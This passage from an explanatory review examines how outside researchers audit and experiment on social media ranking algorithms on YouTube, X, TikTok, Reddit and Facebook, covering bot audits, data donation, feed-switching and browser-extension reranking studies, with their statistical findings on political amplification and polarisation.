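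Both partisan groups saw more of their own side and less of the other side than the balanced accounts did. This is good evidence that X personalised political recommendations, even for accounts that never liked or replied to anything, but poor evidence on whether X favoured one party overall. X's algorithm also chose what the balanced accounts saw, so a boost that it gave one party in every feed would largely cancel out when the partisan accounts are compared with the balanced ones.

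The neutral accounts are more useful on that question, and their feeds leaned right. However, an algorithm with no data about a user probably shows what is popular with everyone else, so the lean may reflect who was attracting attention on X around an election that the Republicans won.

### Separating recommendations from choices

Many audits of YouTube have relied on simulated users that watch whatever the algorithm recommends. *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*, published in 2023, found that the recommendations mostly matched a simulated user's politics. Channels that the researchers classed as problematic, such as those promoting conspiracy theories, never supplied more than 2.5% of recommendations, but over 32% of the simulated users encountered them.

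Such figures do not show how much of what people watch is due to the algorithm. Someone who watches far-right videos may look for them, and might have watched more of them without any recommendations. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) tried to separate the algorithm's influence from users' own preferences in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*.

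They had browsing records from a representative panel of 87,988 Americans, collected between October 2021 and December 2022. From these they chose 125 viewing histories, each 120 videos long. For each history, four bots logged in to YouTube and watched the person's first 60 videos, so that the algorithm had the same information about all of them. One bot then watched the person's next 60 videos. The other three followed recommendations by a fixed rule: the top video in the sidebar, a random video from the sidebar, or a random video from the homepage. The researchers then calculated:

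preference = partisanship of the person's videos − partisanship of the recommended videos

A positive number means the person's own path was more partisan than the one YouTube suggested. The average was positive under all three rules and highest for the homepage. The gap was widest for people who watched the most far-right content. In a second experiment, bots with a far-right history switched to moderate videos. Far-right suggestions essentially disappeared from the sidebar within about 30 videos but lingered on the homepage.

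Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that YouTube's recommendations, if anything, moderate what people watch. This conclusion warrants caution because the people in the panel had been using YouTube normally, so some of their videos presumably came from recommendations. The experiment therefore compares following recommendations blindly with following them selectively, rather than YouTube with and without an algorithm.

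The choice of histories may also have widened the gap. Far-right histories made up 1.12% of the sample, but the team deliberately made them 93 of the 125 histories. It appears to have classified each history by all 120 videos. If so, the second half of a far-right history was partisan partly because the researchers had selected it for that, while the recommendations the bots followed could draw only on the first half. Even an algorithm that perfectly reflected each person's tastes might then appear to steer people toward more moderate videos.

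Despite both problems, the results count against the popular theory that YouTube leads viewers step by step towards extremism. If YouTube did this, the recommended videos would have become more partisan as the bots went on, and the gap between bot and person would have narrowed, but it stayed about the same. However, the records date from after YouTube changed its algorithm in 2019, so they provide little evidence about earlier years.

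### How lifelike an account has to be

Audits of the same platform have often contradicted one another. Some found that YouTube promotes popular, mainstream videos, while others found that it promotes obscure and extreme ones. Chandio and colleagues suspected that differences in method partly explained the contradictions, and tested this by changing one part of an audit at a time.

The researchers trained accounts on 32 videos. Some accounts watched fringe videos, such as ones arguing that the world is flat, which averaged 25,000 views. Others watched mainstream videos on the same subjects, which averaged 5.9 million views. Each account then opened either a fringe or a mainstream "seed" video, and the researchers recorded where the recommendations led. The seed video affected the recommendations much more than the 32 training videos did. Auditors who build a moderate profile and then start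 from an extreme video may therefore mostly be measuring the effect of that video.

Other shortcuts did less harm. Researchers could play only part of each training video, and they could often use a browser that stored YouTube's cookies instead of paying for a real account with its own phone number.

How an account must behave to be lifelike also depends on the platform. In *Uncovering the Interaction Equation*, Habib, Stoldt and colleagues (2024) tested how a user's actions change the home feed on YouTube, Reddit and X. YouTube responded most to likes and to what an account watched, while Reddit responded almost entirely to the communities an account joined. X personalised less than either, and following people had the most noticeable effect there. X also treated engagement with political posts differently from engagement with other subjects. An account that follows people but never likes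 anything may therefore imitate a real user tolerably on X but poorly on YouTube.

An auditor can rarely check such choices against the truth, because the necessary data are in the company's logs. In *Auditing the audits*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti avoided this problem by simulating a platform like Twitter. They trained a model on behavioural data donated by volunteers, including 91,129 likes and 20,724 retweets. The model predicted how likely each of 6,363 simulated users, based on real French accounts, was to like a given tweet and how likely they were to retweet it. The simulation gave every user one feed in reverse-chronological order and another ranked by the sum of the two probabilities.

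This allowed the researchers to run mock audits on a platform where they knew everything. They varied the number of friends (accounts that a user follows) and the session length, meaning how many tweets the user scrolls past. One thing they measured was the typical age of the tweets in each feed:

| Simulated audit | Median age, chronological feed | Median age, ranked feed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
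| Accounts with 10 to 100 friends | 2.8 hours | 4.8 hours | 1.7 |
| Accounts with realistic numbers of friends | 47 minutes | 4.5 hours | 5.8 |
| Sessions of 10 tweets | 25 minutes | 4.5 hours | 10.8 |
| Sessions of 50 tweets | 67 minutes | 4.5 hours | 4.1 |

When an account follows few people, its chronological feed includes older tweets to fill the screen, so it looks more like the ranked feed. An audit whose accounts follow too few people will therefore understate how much ranking changes the feed. Short sessions have the opposite effect, because ten tweets cover only the newest part of a chronological feed. The two errors may not cancel out in an audit that makes both.

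Both mistakes are common. About three-quarters of Twitter users follow more than 150 accounts, but the partisan accounts in the audit by Ye and colleagues followed only 14. That audit measured posts from strangers, which the simulation leaves out, so the size of the error there is unknown. The volunteers' median session was 30 tweets. In an audit of the top ten tweets, ranking would appear to reduce the variety of authors by 40%, compared with about 30% for sessions of realistic length.

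Across all simulated users, ranking amplified right-wing members of the French parliament more than left-wing ones, much as Huszár and colleagues had found for politicians in most of the countries they examined in Twitter's own study. When Bouchaud and Ramaciotti looked at left-wing and right-wing users separately, the ranking mostly showed people more of the politicians they already agreed with. Far-left users saw 42% more tweets from Communist members and 31% fewer from President Macron's party. The right can therefore gain an overall advantage even if no rule favours it.

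For far-left users, the effect of ranking also depended on the measure. Ranking increased their views of tweets from the far-left party La France Insoumise by 34%, but 10% fewer of them saw at least one such tweet. Twitter used the second measure, reach.

The simulated algorithm is much simpler than Twitter's. It uses only likes and retweets, recommends nothing from strangers, and doesn't learn from one session to the next. The simulation shows that these design choices can change an audit's result, but researchers can't use its percentages to correct audits of the real platform.

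### When the platform notices

Platforms try to remove automated accounts, and an auditor's account looks much like a spammer's. Ibrahim and colleagues started 567 runs on TikTok, but only 323 were usable. TikTok shut down some accounts, internet outages stopped other runs, and the team excluded accounts that had watched too few videos. They had planned to continue until after the presidential inauguration in January 2025, but stronger bot detection ended data collection on 11 November 2024. They had usable runs in Texas for only 18 of the 27 weeks.

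Losing this many accounts can bias a comparison if one side's accounts survive longer. To address this, the team paired Republican and Democratic accounts from the same state and week and compared the same number of videos from each. This corrects for unequal viewing, but not for any difference between the accounts that TikTok caught and those it missed.

A platform could also leave a suspicious account open but show it a different feed, which would look like ordinary data to an outside auditor. Chandio and colleagues note that bot detectors look for signs such as a browser that loads pages without a mouse click, and that a site may treat suspected bots differently.

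Evading detection is expensive, which helps explain why many audits have been small. Two Twitter audits in spring 2020 used only eight accounts each, so one odd account could noticeably change the result. *YouTube's recommendation algorithm is left-leaning in the United States* (2023) describes an audit with 360 bots, each with a common American name and its own phone number.

### Who a user is and what a user does

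Suppose an audit finds that TikTok shows older users more political videos. The app may be responding to the age on their profiles, or it may be showing them more political videos because they watch more of them. Only the first would mean that the app treats people differently because of their age. The two explanations are hard to separate in studies of real people, because age and behaviour are correlated. Scripted accounts often have the same problem, because researchers give the "older" and "younger" accounts different scripts, so the accounts differ in behaviour as well as age.

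Morosini and colleagues separated the effect of an account's profile on X from the effect of its behavior by having a language model, GPT-4o, operate the accounts. They wrote 14 personas, using census data for age, sex, race, education and location and a Pew Research Center survey for political outlook. GPT-4o ran 80 accounts for each persona. Twenty had profiles that matched the persona, and the other 60 had profiles that differed from it in one respect: 20 in age, 20 in gender and 20 in location. The model had the same instructions for all 80, so an account with a young progressive persona would behave like one even if its profile gave an older person's birth date.

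For a behaviour π and two profiles s₁ and s₀, the quantity they wanted was:

effect of the profile = E[Y | s₁, π] − E[Y | s₀, π]

Here Y is an outcome, such as the share of toxic posts in the feed, and E is its average. Because π is the same on both sides, the difference comes from how X responds to the profile.

The 1,120 accounts ran from 5 to 28 November 2024 and never posted. Each day, every account had eight sessions of about ten minutes, half on the "For You" feed and half on the chronological "Following" feed. For every post, the model chose whether to like it, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it. The instructions encouraged the model to do something active at least once every five posts.

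The profile made little difference on average. Two of 18 tests reached the usual threshold for significance, but neither remained significant after correction for the number of tests. Among individual personas, 26 of 252 estimates were significant, compared with about 13 expected by chance. Joint tests also rejected the hypothesis that profiles had no effect. X may use age, gender and location differently for different kinds of user, with effects that cancel out in the average. But each persona estimate is based on groups of only 20 accounts, and the researchers call this part exploratory.

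The comparison of the two feeds produced clearer results. Morosini and colleagues divided the share of each type of post in "For You" by its share in "Following", so the result does not depend on how much an account scrolled:

| Type of post | Share of "Following" | Amplification, all accounts | Left-leaning accounts | Right-leaning accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political | 38.0% | +14% | +18% | +9% |
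| Right-leaning | 14.9% | +23% | +22% | +25% |
| Left-leaning | 6.5% | −6% (not significant) | −1% (not significant) | −17% |
| Toxic | 3.9% | +39% | +80% | −4% (not significant) |
| Polarising | 14.0% | +32% | +37% | +26% |

These percentages are relative to different starting shares. The 39% increase in toxic posts raised their share of the feed from 3.9% to about 5.4%, while the 14% increase in political posts added more than five percentage points.

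Right-leaning posts gained even among left-leaning accounts, which Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's simulation would not predict. If the algorithm had only been matching posts to people's politics, left-leaning accounts should have received more left-leaning posts. The result is consistent with a general advantage for right-leaning posts on X in November 2024, but it does not show that anyone at X intended one. Right-leaning posts may have attracted more engagement from everyone in the weeks after Donald Trump's victory.

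X's recommendations had also shaped the baseline, the "Following" feed, because each account had chosen whom to follow from X's page of suggested accounts before the experiment. Lum and Lazovich's simulation showed that this can hide amplification, so the figures may understate how much X's recommendations as a whole favoured some authors.

Accounts run by a language model are less predictable than scripted ones, but they still aren't real users. Biases in how GPT-4o imitates a conservative or a progressive largely cancel out when researchers compare two profiles with the same persona, but not when they compare the feeds, because the algorithm learns from the posts GPT-4o likes. All the accounts were also new, and X may treat users with years of history differently.

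Researchers are trying to make such agents more realistic. Cao and Shen's *AuditAgent* describes an agent that operates an app through its screen and can cope with layout changes. *PersonaAct* (2026) concerns short-video apps, where agents that read only text miss the pictures and sound that keep people watching. More convincing agents should produce better audits, but spammers can use the same techniques, so platforms have good reason to get better at detecting these agents.

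### Recording what real people see

Real users have histories, friends and habits that nobody needs to invent. In data donation, users give researchers a record of what they saw or did on a platform. Some request their own data from the company, which European privacy law has made easier, and pass it on. Others install a browser extension that records the feed as they scroll. (Some extensions also change the feed, which turns an audit into an experiment.)

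Bouchaud and colleagues used a browser extension called Horus to study Twitter in France. They recruited volunteers through newspapers, radio and advertisements on Twitter, and promised each a personal report on the political diversity of their feed. The main analysis covered 463 people who used Twitter on a computer between 3 March and 6 April 2023. To keep the count of friends' tweets manageable, the team looked up only accounts that at least two volunteers followed. These accounts made up 62% of a typical volunteer's friends but wrote 90% of the friends' tweets that appeared on screen.

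The researchers estimated each account's politics from whom it retweeted, then calculated their reader-side ratio for different groups of friends. For the 51 far-left volunteers, the algorithm amplified tweets from far-left friends by 21.8%. For the 92 volunteers on the left or centre-left, it amplified tweets from like-minded friends by 21.1% and reduced the visibility of tweets from right-leaning friends by 31.4%.

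The 33 centre-right volunteers had the opposite experience. Tweets from like-minded friends were 23.8% less visible than their numbers would suggest (plausibly anywhere from 5% to 43%), and those from friends further to the right were 88% more visible (31% to 168%). The ranges are wide and the groups were small, but the results make it hard to say simply that Twitter put people in an echo chamber. Too few far-right users volunteered for the team to draw conclusions about them.

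Bouchaud and colleagues also compared tweets from strangers with those the volunteers' friends had posted. For far-left volunteers, far-right tweets were 4.2 times as common among the strangers' tweets. For those on the left and centre-left, they were 3.7 times as common. The algorithm was therefore showing left-wing users more of their own side among friends' tweets and more of the far right among strangers' tweets, and an audit that covered only one of these parts of the feed would have missed the pattern in the other.

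The team also found that the algorithm amplified toxic and emotional tweets and made neutral ones less visible. Milli and colleagues studied emotion in more detail in the United States, where they asked people what they thought of the tweets.

The 806 participants came from an online marketplace for paid survey work and took part between 11 and 27 February 2023. A browser extension hid the page while it recorded the first ten tweets in each person's ranked feed. At the same time, the researchers used Twitter's interface to collect the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated all of these tweets, about twenty each, in random order. For each tweet, they reported what emotions the author expressed, how the tweet made them feel, whether it attacked a political group and whether they wanted to see more like it.

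Tweets in the ranked feed expressed more anger than those in the chronological feed, by 0.47 standard deviations. If ratings followed a bell curve, the average ranked tweet would be angrier than about 68% of chronological ones. Among political tweets, the difference was 0.75 standard deviations. Ranked tweets were also more hostile towards the other political side, by 0.24 standard deviations, and participants felt slightly worse about that side after reading them (0.17) and slightly better about their own (0.08).

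The researchers predicted that the ranked feed would make users happier and less angry, because Twitter wanted users to come back. Users did feel a little happier, but they also felt angrier, sadder and more anxious.

Participants liked the ranked tweets slightly more overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they liked the political tweets that the algorithm chose less than those in the chronological feed, by 0.18 standard deviations. A company can defend an angry feed by saying that it gives people what they want. Twitter's own tests support that defence, because users spent more time with the ranked feed, but the participants' ratings of political tweets are evidence against it.

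Giving people what they say they want also has drawbacks. Milli and colleagues built a comparison feed from each participant's ten highest-rated tweets. It was less angry and less partisan than the ranked feed, mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the other side. Participants saw fewer attacks on their own side, but attacks on the other side were about as common in both feeds.

The researchers had published their hypotheses and planned tests in advance. GPT-4 gave broadly similar answers when it rated the tweets in place of the participants, so the result is unlikely to come only from partisan readers reading anger into the tweets. However, the participants were not typical of Twitter users. About 53% were under 35, compared with 33% in a national survey, and 56% were Democrats, compared with 43%.

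Both studies also depended on people who used Twitter on a computer and agreed to install an extension. People who worry about privacy probably refused, and phone users' feeds may have differed. Each study covered only a few weeks in early 2023, and both relied on the interface that Twitter stopped offering to academics for free that year.

Neither study shows that the ranked feed changed anyone's politics. Milli and colleagues recorded reactions immediately after each tweet, and irritation at the other party may fade within hours. Their findings are compatible with the Facebook experiments, which detected no effect on polarisation, since people can find a feed unpleasant every day without becoming more partisan. However, if users have adapted to the ranking by writing angrier tweets, those tweets will appear in the chronological feed too, so the audits may understate the algorithm's influence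 on what people see.

### What outsiders can establish

The best-supported finding from these audits is that the ranked feed on Twitter, and later X, contained more hostile material than a feed of followed accounts. Milli and colleagues found this in the United States using readers' own ratings, Bouchaud and colleagues in France using an automated classifier, and Morosini and colleagues after the 2024 election using artificial accounts. A flaw in one study, such as young volunteers or an unrealistic bot, does not apply to all three. The Facebook experiment with chronological feeds is consistent with this finding.

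The evidence that algorithms favour one political side is weaker. The two large audits from 2024 found an advantage for the right on TikTok and X, while the earlier audit with 360 bots concluded that YouTube leaned left. These differing results are mildly reassuring about the method, since using artificial accounts does not seem to guarantee a particular answer. But the French volunteers' results varied with their own politics, and none of these audits can separate the effect of the algorithm's rules from that of the supply and popularity of partisan posts.

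Outsiders can also study questions a company has little commercial reason to investigate. In *Empire Amplifier*, Escher, Yrysov and colleagues (2026) examined a fear among parents in Kyrgyzstan that YouTube was teaching their children to speak Russian instead of Kyrgyz. Their artificial accounts searched for and watched the sort of videos children there enjoy, and research assistants at a university in Bishkek labelled the languages in 10,741 videos.

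YouTube mostly recommended videos in languages other than Kyrgyz. An account that had watched a series of Kyrgyz cartoons was likely to get fewer Kyrgyz recommendations than a new account with no history. The results were similar in Bishkek and in a village where people rarely speak Russian. The audit can't show how much of this is due to a shortage of Kyrgyz videos, though the researchers note that UNICEF and a state television channel both publish Kyrgyz cartoons. When they repeated the audit in Algeria, YouTube mostly recommended recitations of the Quran, and they decided they knew too little about local concerns to interpret the result.

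Escher and colleagues tested several ways of changing what YouTube recommends, and found that children got significantly fewer Russian videos when they shared a device with older relatives instead of having their own phones. Parents in Kyrgyzstan could use the findings without knowing the cause.

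## Outside experiments run without the platform's permission

An audit can record what an algorithm shows people, but to learn whether a feed changes their opinions, researchers have to give similar people different feeds. Outside researchers have found two ways to do this without the platform's permission. They can pay users to switch between feeds the platform already offers, such as X's ranked "For You" tab and chronological "Following" tab. Or they can ask volunteers to install a browser extension that reorders posts before they appear.

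Switching a setting tests the company's real algorithm, but only against alternatives the company provides. Re-ordering posts can test feeds no company has offered, but gives less direct evidence about what the company's own ranking does.

### Paying people to switch feeds

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that used X's two tabs in the summer of 2023, more than six months after Elon Musk bought the company. The polling firm YouGov recruited Americans who used X at least several times a month. After a first survey, which 6,043 people completed, YouGov's software randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds. Participants earned $2.50 for keeping to that feed and answering a second survey about seven weeks later, and 4,965 of them answered it.

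Most participants seem to have used the feed they were assigned. In the second survey, 85% said they had done so always or most of the time. A smaller group ran an extension that recorded their feed setting, and 89% of them had the assigned one. The main results are intention-to-treat effects.

Before the experiment, 76% of participants used the algorithmic feed, which is X's default, and 24% used the chronological one. Random assignment therefore produced four groups, and the researchers compared people only with others who had started on the same feed:

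| | Stayed chronological | Switched to algorithmic | Stayed algorithmic | Switched to chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 626 | 580 | 1,918 | 1,841 |
| Republican policy priorities | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Investigations into Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Anti-Zelensky sentiment | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Used X no less than before | 76.8% | 82.1% | 80.5% | 78.9% |

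The first measure appears to be the share of a person's top three policy priorities that Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime. Turning the algorithm on raised this share by 4.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 8.7). Turning it on also made people 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable (0.8 to 10.2) and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively (1.8 to 13.0). Turning the algorithm off changed each measure by about a point or less, and none of the changes was statistically significant.

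Gauthier and colleagues also combined every question on policy and current events into a single index, because a team that asks many questions can always pick out the striking answers. Turning the algorithm on moved the index 0.12 standard deviations in the conservative direction (P = 0.004), and turning it off moved the index 0.02 standard deviations in the same direction.

Neither switch detectably changed partisanship or affective polarisation. People came to rank issues more as Republicans do without becoming more attached to the Republican Party or more hostile to the other side. The University of St.Gallen, in its summary of the study, suggests that opinions on current issues shift faster than deeper political identities, which may take much longer than seven weeks to change. Views shifted mainly among Republicans and independents and barely changed among Democrats, though the sample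 is too small to measure such differences reliably.

### Whom people follow afterwards

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry between turning the algorithm on and turning it off to what people do while it is running. Hundreds of participants ran an extension that captured the first 100 posts in each of their two feeds. Compared with the chronological feed, the algorithmic one contained 58% fewer posts from news organisations and 27% more from political activists. Conservative posts were 20% more common and liberal ones 3% more common. The average algorithmic post had nearly five times as many likes.

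The researchers then looked at which accounts 2,387 of the participants followed. Those who had switched the algorithm on followed more conservative activists (by 0.18 standard deviations) than those who had stayed on the chronological feed, but they did not follow a larger number of liberal accounts. People who switched the algorithm off kept following much the same accounts as before, so they still saw posts from those accounts, now in date order.

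Lum and Lazovich produced this effect in a simulation, and here it appeared in real accounts. By the end of the experiment, people who had switched the algorithm on had 60% more posts from conservative accounts in their chronological feeds than people who had not. The estimate is rough because only 599 people ran the extension at that stage, and if they resembled the full sample, about 145 of them had started on the chronological feed.

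This pattern could arise without any political intention at X. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, argues in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026) that the algorithm promotes whatever political content is most engaging. In the United States in 2023, that content happened to be more conservative, but it might not be elsewhere.

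The explanation fits the data, but the experiment doesn't establish it. New follows may have changed people's opinions, or people may have changed their opinions first and then followed accounts that matched them. Philine Widmer, one of the researchers, told PsyPost (2026) that the team had not expected the effects to run so clearly in one direction, so the asymmetry was explained only after it was found.

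The paper attributes a lasting effect to "initial" exposure to the algorithm, but many of the people on the chronological feed in 2023 had probably used the ranked one before, since Twitter had ranked its home timeline since 2016. If exposure has a lasting effect, their opinions should already have reflected some of it when the study began. The theory could still be right if the algorithm's political effect was mostly new under Musk, or if these people had left the ranked feed early. A more direct test would be to turn the algorithm on for seven weeks, turn it off for the same people, and measure whether their opinions moved back.

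### How firm the result is

The width of the confidence interval gives a sense of how small an effect this experiment could have found. For policy priorities:

standard error = (8.7 − 0.7) ÷ (2 × 1.96) ≈ 2.0 points

smallest effect with an 80% chance of detection ≈ 2.8 × 2.04 ≈ 5.7 points

The reported effect of 4.7 points is smaller than that, and the other two headline results also fall below their thresholds, which are about 6.7 points for the Trump question and 8.0 for the Zelensky question. The effects may still be real, but estimates from studies in this position tend to be too large. If the true effect on priorities were 2 points, an experiment of this size would find a significant result only about one time in six, and the estimate would have to be at least 4 points, double the true effect, to be significant. The direction of the shift therefore deserves more confidence than its size.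 The combined index is the best evidence for the direction, because random noise in the separate questions partly cancels out.

The comparison between turning the algorithm on and turning it off is another weak point, because one effect can be significant and the other not without the two differing significantly. If the algorithm's influence were fully reversible, turning it off would undo the effect of turning it on, so the two effects would add up to zero. For policy priorities they add up to 4.7 + 0.9 = 5.6 points. The two estimates come from different people, so the standard error of the sum is √(2.0² + 1.1²), or about 2.3. If the true sum were zero, an estimate at least this far from zero would occur by chance only about 1.5% of the time (P ≈ 0.015).

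The same calculation gives P ≈ 0.10 for the question about the Trump investigations, which is not significant, and P ≈ 0.004 for the combined index. Overall, the asymmetry is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, though the Trump question alone is not enough to establish it.

The cause of the asymmetry is less certain, because the people who turned the algorithm on differed from those who turned it off. The "on" result comes entirely from the 24% who had deliberately chosen a chronological feed. They were slightly older, more often white and college-educated, and more likely to use X for hard news. Gauthier and colleagues reweighted the two groups to match on such traits, and the asymmetry remained, but they acknowledge that they could not match people on personality. People who insist on controlling their own feed might react more strongly to an algorithmic feed, or might notice it more.

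The pattern in the table depends heavily on the 626 people who stayed on the chronological feed. They differ from the other three groups on all three political questions, while those groups are within three points of one another. This could be a sign of lasting influence, with seven weeks of the algorithm bringing newcomers level with its regular users. It could also mean that those 626 people happened to be a little more liberal on these issues from the start. The researchers asked about policy and current events only in the second survey, so nobody can check where each group began. Randomisation makes a large initial gap unlikely, and the results held when the team adjusted for party, age, education and other traits from the first survey.

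Participants also knew which feed they had. They did not know the hypotheses, and knowing their feed seems unlikely to have made them view Zelensky less favourably, but an experiment that hid the change from them would rule out that possibility. The team has published its anonymised data and code, so other researchers can repeat the analysis, although the text of the posts and the lists of followed accounts remain private.

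### Re-ordering posts in the browser

A browser extension can alter any page its user opens, so outsiders can use one to change a feed without access to the platform's servers. The 2021 paper *Perspective-taking to Reduce Affective Polarization on Social Media* describes an early example, in which a "Flip my feed" button replaced a Twitter user's timeline with a reconstruction of a stranger's, drawn from 200 left-leaning and right-leaning accounts.

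Later extensions work more discreetly. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) explain the method and supply code for it in *Reranking Social Media Feeds*. When the page requests posts from the platform, the extension intercepts the reply and sends the posts to the researchers' server. Software there scores the posts, for example for hostility, and returns them in a new order, which the page displays as usual. The control group's posts can be sent through the same server and returned in their original order, so that both groups wait equally long.

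The extension can easily move a post down by holding it back until the user has scrolled far enough. Moving a post up is harder because the extension has only the posts that the platform sent. Researchers who want to show more posts of a certain kind have to get them elsewhere, such as from other participants' feeds.

These changes appear only on the volunteer's own screen. *Outer Limits* (2026), which describes a similar tool for Reddit, contrasts this with an experiment on the forum r/ChangeMyView, where researchers posted AI-generated comments among users who had not agreed to take part. Changing only the volunteers' screens avoids experimenting on other users, but researchers should still tell the volunteers honestly how they altered the feed.

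### Hostile posts, moved up and down

The same team used the method on X during the 2024 presidential campaign. *Science* published the results in November 2025, and an earlier version appeared as Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues' *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024). During the ten-day experiment, the extension only recorded the feed for the first three days, then re-ordered it for the next seven.

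A language model checked each political post for eight things, including contempt for the other party, support for political violence, opposition to bipartisanship and support for undemocratic practices. Posts with at least four of these counted as hostile, and they made up 10.6% of what participants saw before the changes began.

The researchers ran two experiments side by side, each with its own control group. In one, with 727 people, the extension pushed hostile posts far down the feed, and participants saw 91% fewer of them. In the other, with 529 people, it inserted hostile posts from other participants' feeds, and exposure rose by 23%. The day after their experiment ended, participants rated their feelings towards the opposing party on a "thermometer" from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm).

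People who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group (95% interval 0.15 to 4.06). People who saw more felt 2.48 degrees colder (0.17 to 4.79). The team equates each shift to at least three years of the long-run rise in American partisan hostility.

Each interval only just excludes zero, so neither result would be convincing alone. Together they are stronger evidence, because two separate experiments moved feelings in opposite directions, as the theory predicted. If the true effects are the same size, pooling the estimates gives about 2.3 degrees, with an interval from roughly 0.8 to 3.8.

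It is odd that the two estimated effects are the same size, because the first treatment removed nearly ten hostile posts out of every hundred, while the second added only two or three. Adding hostility may do more harm than removing it does good, as Nyhan and colleagues suspected might be true on Facebook. The inserted posts may also have been more provocative than those already in the feed. But the intervals are wide enough that one true effect could be several times the other.

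Asked afterwards, 74% of participants said the extension had made no difference to their experience, and the others guessed at changes the researchers had not made. This makes it less likely that participants gave the answers they thought the researchers wanted. In short surveys inside the feed, people who saw fewer hostile posts also reported less anger and sadness, and those who saw extra ones reported more. These emotional effects had disappeared by the final survey, and the team did not check how long the change in warmth lasted.

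In Science Media Centre Spain's *Independent research shows that X's (Twitter's) algorithm can influence political polarisation*, Daniel Gayo Avello, a computer scientist at the University of Oviedo, considers the experiment a direct challenge to the Meta collaboration's null results. Quattrociocchi offers a way to reconcile the findings, suggesting that showing people less from their own side may do little, while showing them less animosity has a measurable effect. This explanation fits Nyhan and colleagues' experiment well but the chronological experiment less well, since the chronological feed contained 43% fewer uncivil posts and still had no detectable effect on polarisation after three months.

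A similar puzzle arises on X. Milli and colleagues found that Twitter's ranking favoured posts hostile to the other side, and Piccardi and colleagues found that seeing such posts makes people colder towards that side. Together, these findings imply that turning on X's algorithm should increase affective polarisation, but Gauthier and colleagues tested this and found no increase. Timing may partly explain the difference, because Gauthier's experiment took place in a quiet summer and Piccardi's during a presidential campaign. Who took part probably matters too. Piccardi and colleagues accepted only people whose feeds were at least 5% political, which excluded about a quarter of those they screened, and told them to use X every day in a browser.

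The re-ranking experiment therefore shows that a certain kind of post affects feelings in the short run. It did not measure how many such posts X's own algorithm adds to feeds, so it does not show how much the algorithm contributes to this effect.

### Five new algorithms on three platforms

A seven-day experiment is too short to tell a lasting change from a passing mood. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) ran a much longer test in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*. They invited researchers to submit ranking algorithms that might benefit society, had a panel of academics choose three, and added two of their own. From September 2024 to February 2025, an extension applied these algorithms to Facebook, X and Reddit simultaneously.

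Each participant had one algorithm or the control condition throughout:

- *Uprank Bridging* favoured posts and comments with qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning.
- *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* did the same and also pushed down insults and moral outrage.
- *Challenging Stereotypes* replaced political posts with ones that defied expectations, such as a liberal group taking a conservative position.
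- *Diverse Approval* replaced posts on political and social issues with ones that a language model predicted both Republicans and Democrats would value.
- *Add News* inserted stories from 95 credible outlets of varied politics, on topics that matched the user's interests.

The five algorithms reduced an index of affective polarisation by an average of 0.027 standard deviations, in an analysis the team had planned in advance. The gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and towards the other shrank by 1.5 degrees. All five estimates showed a reduction in polarisation, but only those for *Add News* (0.044) and *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* (0.042) were statistically significant on their own. The sample was too small to show that any algorithm was better than another.

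The 1.5 degrees that Stray and colleagues report is a change in the gap between participants' warmth towards their own party and towards the other. Part of that gap closed because participants felt cooler towards their own side, so their warmth towards opponents rose by less than 1.5 degrees. Stray and colleagues describe their result as similar to the 2.1 degrees that Piccardi and colleagues found, but that figure measures only the change in warmth towards the other party.

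An effect of 0.027 standard deviations is consistent with the Meta experiments, because Nyhan and colleagues could confidently rule out only effects of 0.12 or more. It is also close to the 0.031 that Allcott and colleagues estimated for leaving Facebook altogether. If both estimates are roughly right, re-ordering a few feeds and spending five extra weeks without Facebook have similarly small effects on partisan feeling.

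The statistical evidence for the polarisation result is not strong. Polarisation was one of ten outcomes the team had named in advance, and the result passes the usual 5% threshold for a single test. With ten tests, the strictest correction would require P below 0.005. This result probably misses even 0.01, since the paper marks other findings as reaching that level but not this one. The effect is in the direction that the theory predicted and earlier experiments had found, which gives it some support. But the algorithms had no detectable effect on empathy for the other party, support for political violence, well-being or knowledge of the news, even when they added news to the feed.

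Keeping participants was the biggest practical problem. The extension had 17,095 installations, but only 9,386 people kept it for at least a week and were included in the analysis. The last survey, in January 2025, drew 3,739 responses, short of the roughly 12,000 the team had hoped for. People left the treatment and control groups at similar rates, which helps keep the comparison between them valid. But the results come from unusually patient volunteers, 62% of whom leaned Democratic.

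Participants spent about 22 seconds a day less on Facebook and 12 seconds less on Reddit, but 19 seconds more on X. An outsider's algorithm should not have been able to increase time spent on X if X's own ranking were already the best possible way to hold people's attention. Participants also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, mainly because of *Add News* and *Challenging Stereotypes*. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's blog post *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, the organisers say that they had no real chance to test the feeds on users first, and that news about the other side may simply be "kind of a downer".

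The project was independent of the platforms it tested but not of the wider industry. Jigsaw, a unit of Google, helped fund it, supplied the classifiers used in two of the algorithms and employed some of the co-authors. Google owns none of the three platforms, so it had less at stake than Meta did in 2020.

### Building the feed from scratch

Bluesky, a smaller network that resembles early Twitter, lets anyone write a ranking algorithm and offer it to other users. Greenwood and Garg run a feed of scientific papers there, which has more than 1,000 daily users (*Paper Skygest*, 2026). Researchers can run experiments on such a network without the company's permission or a browser extension.

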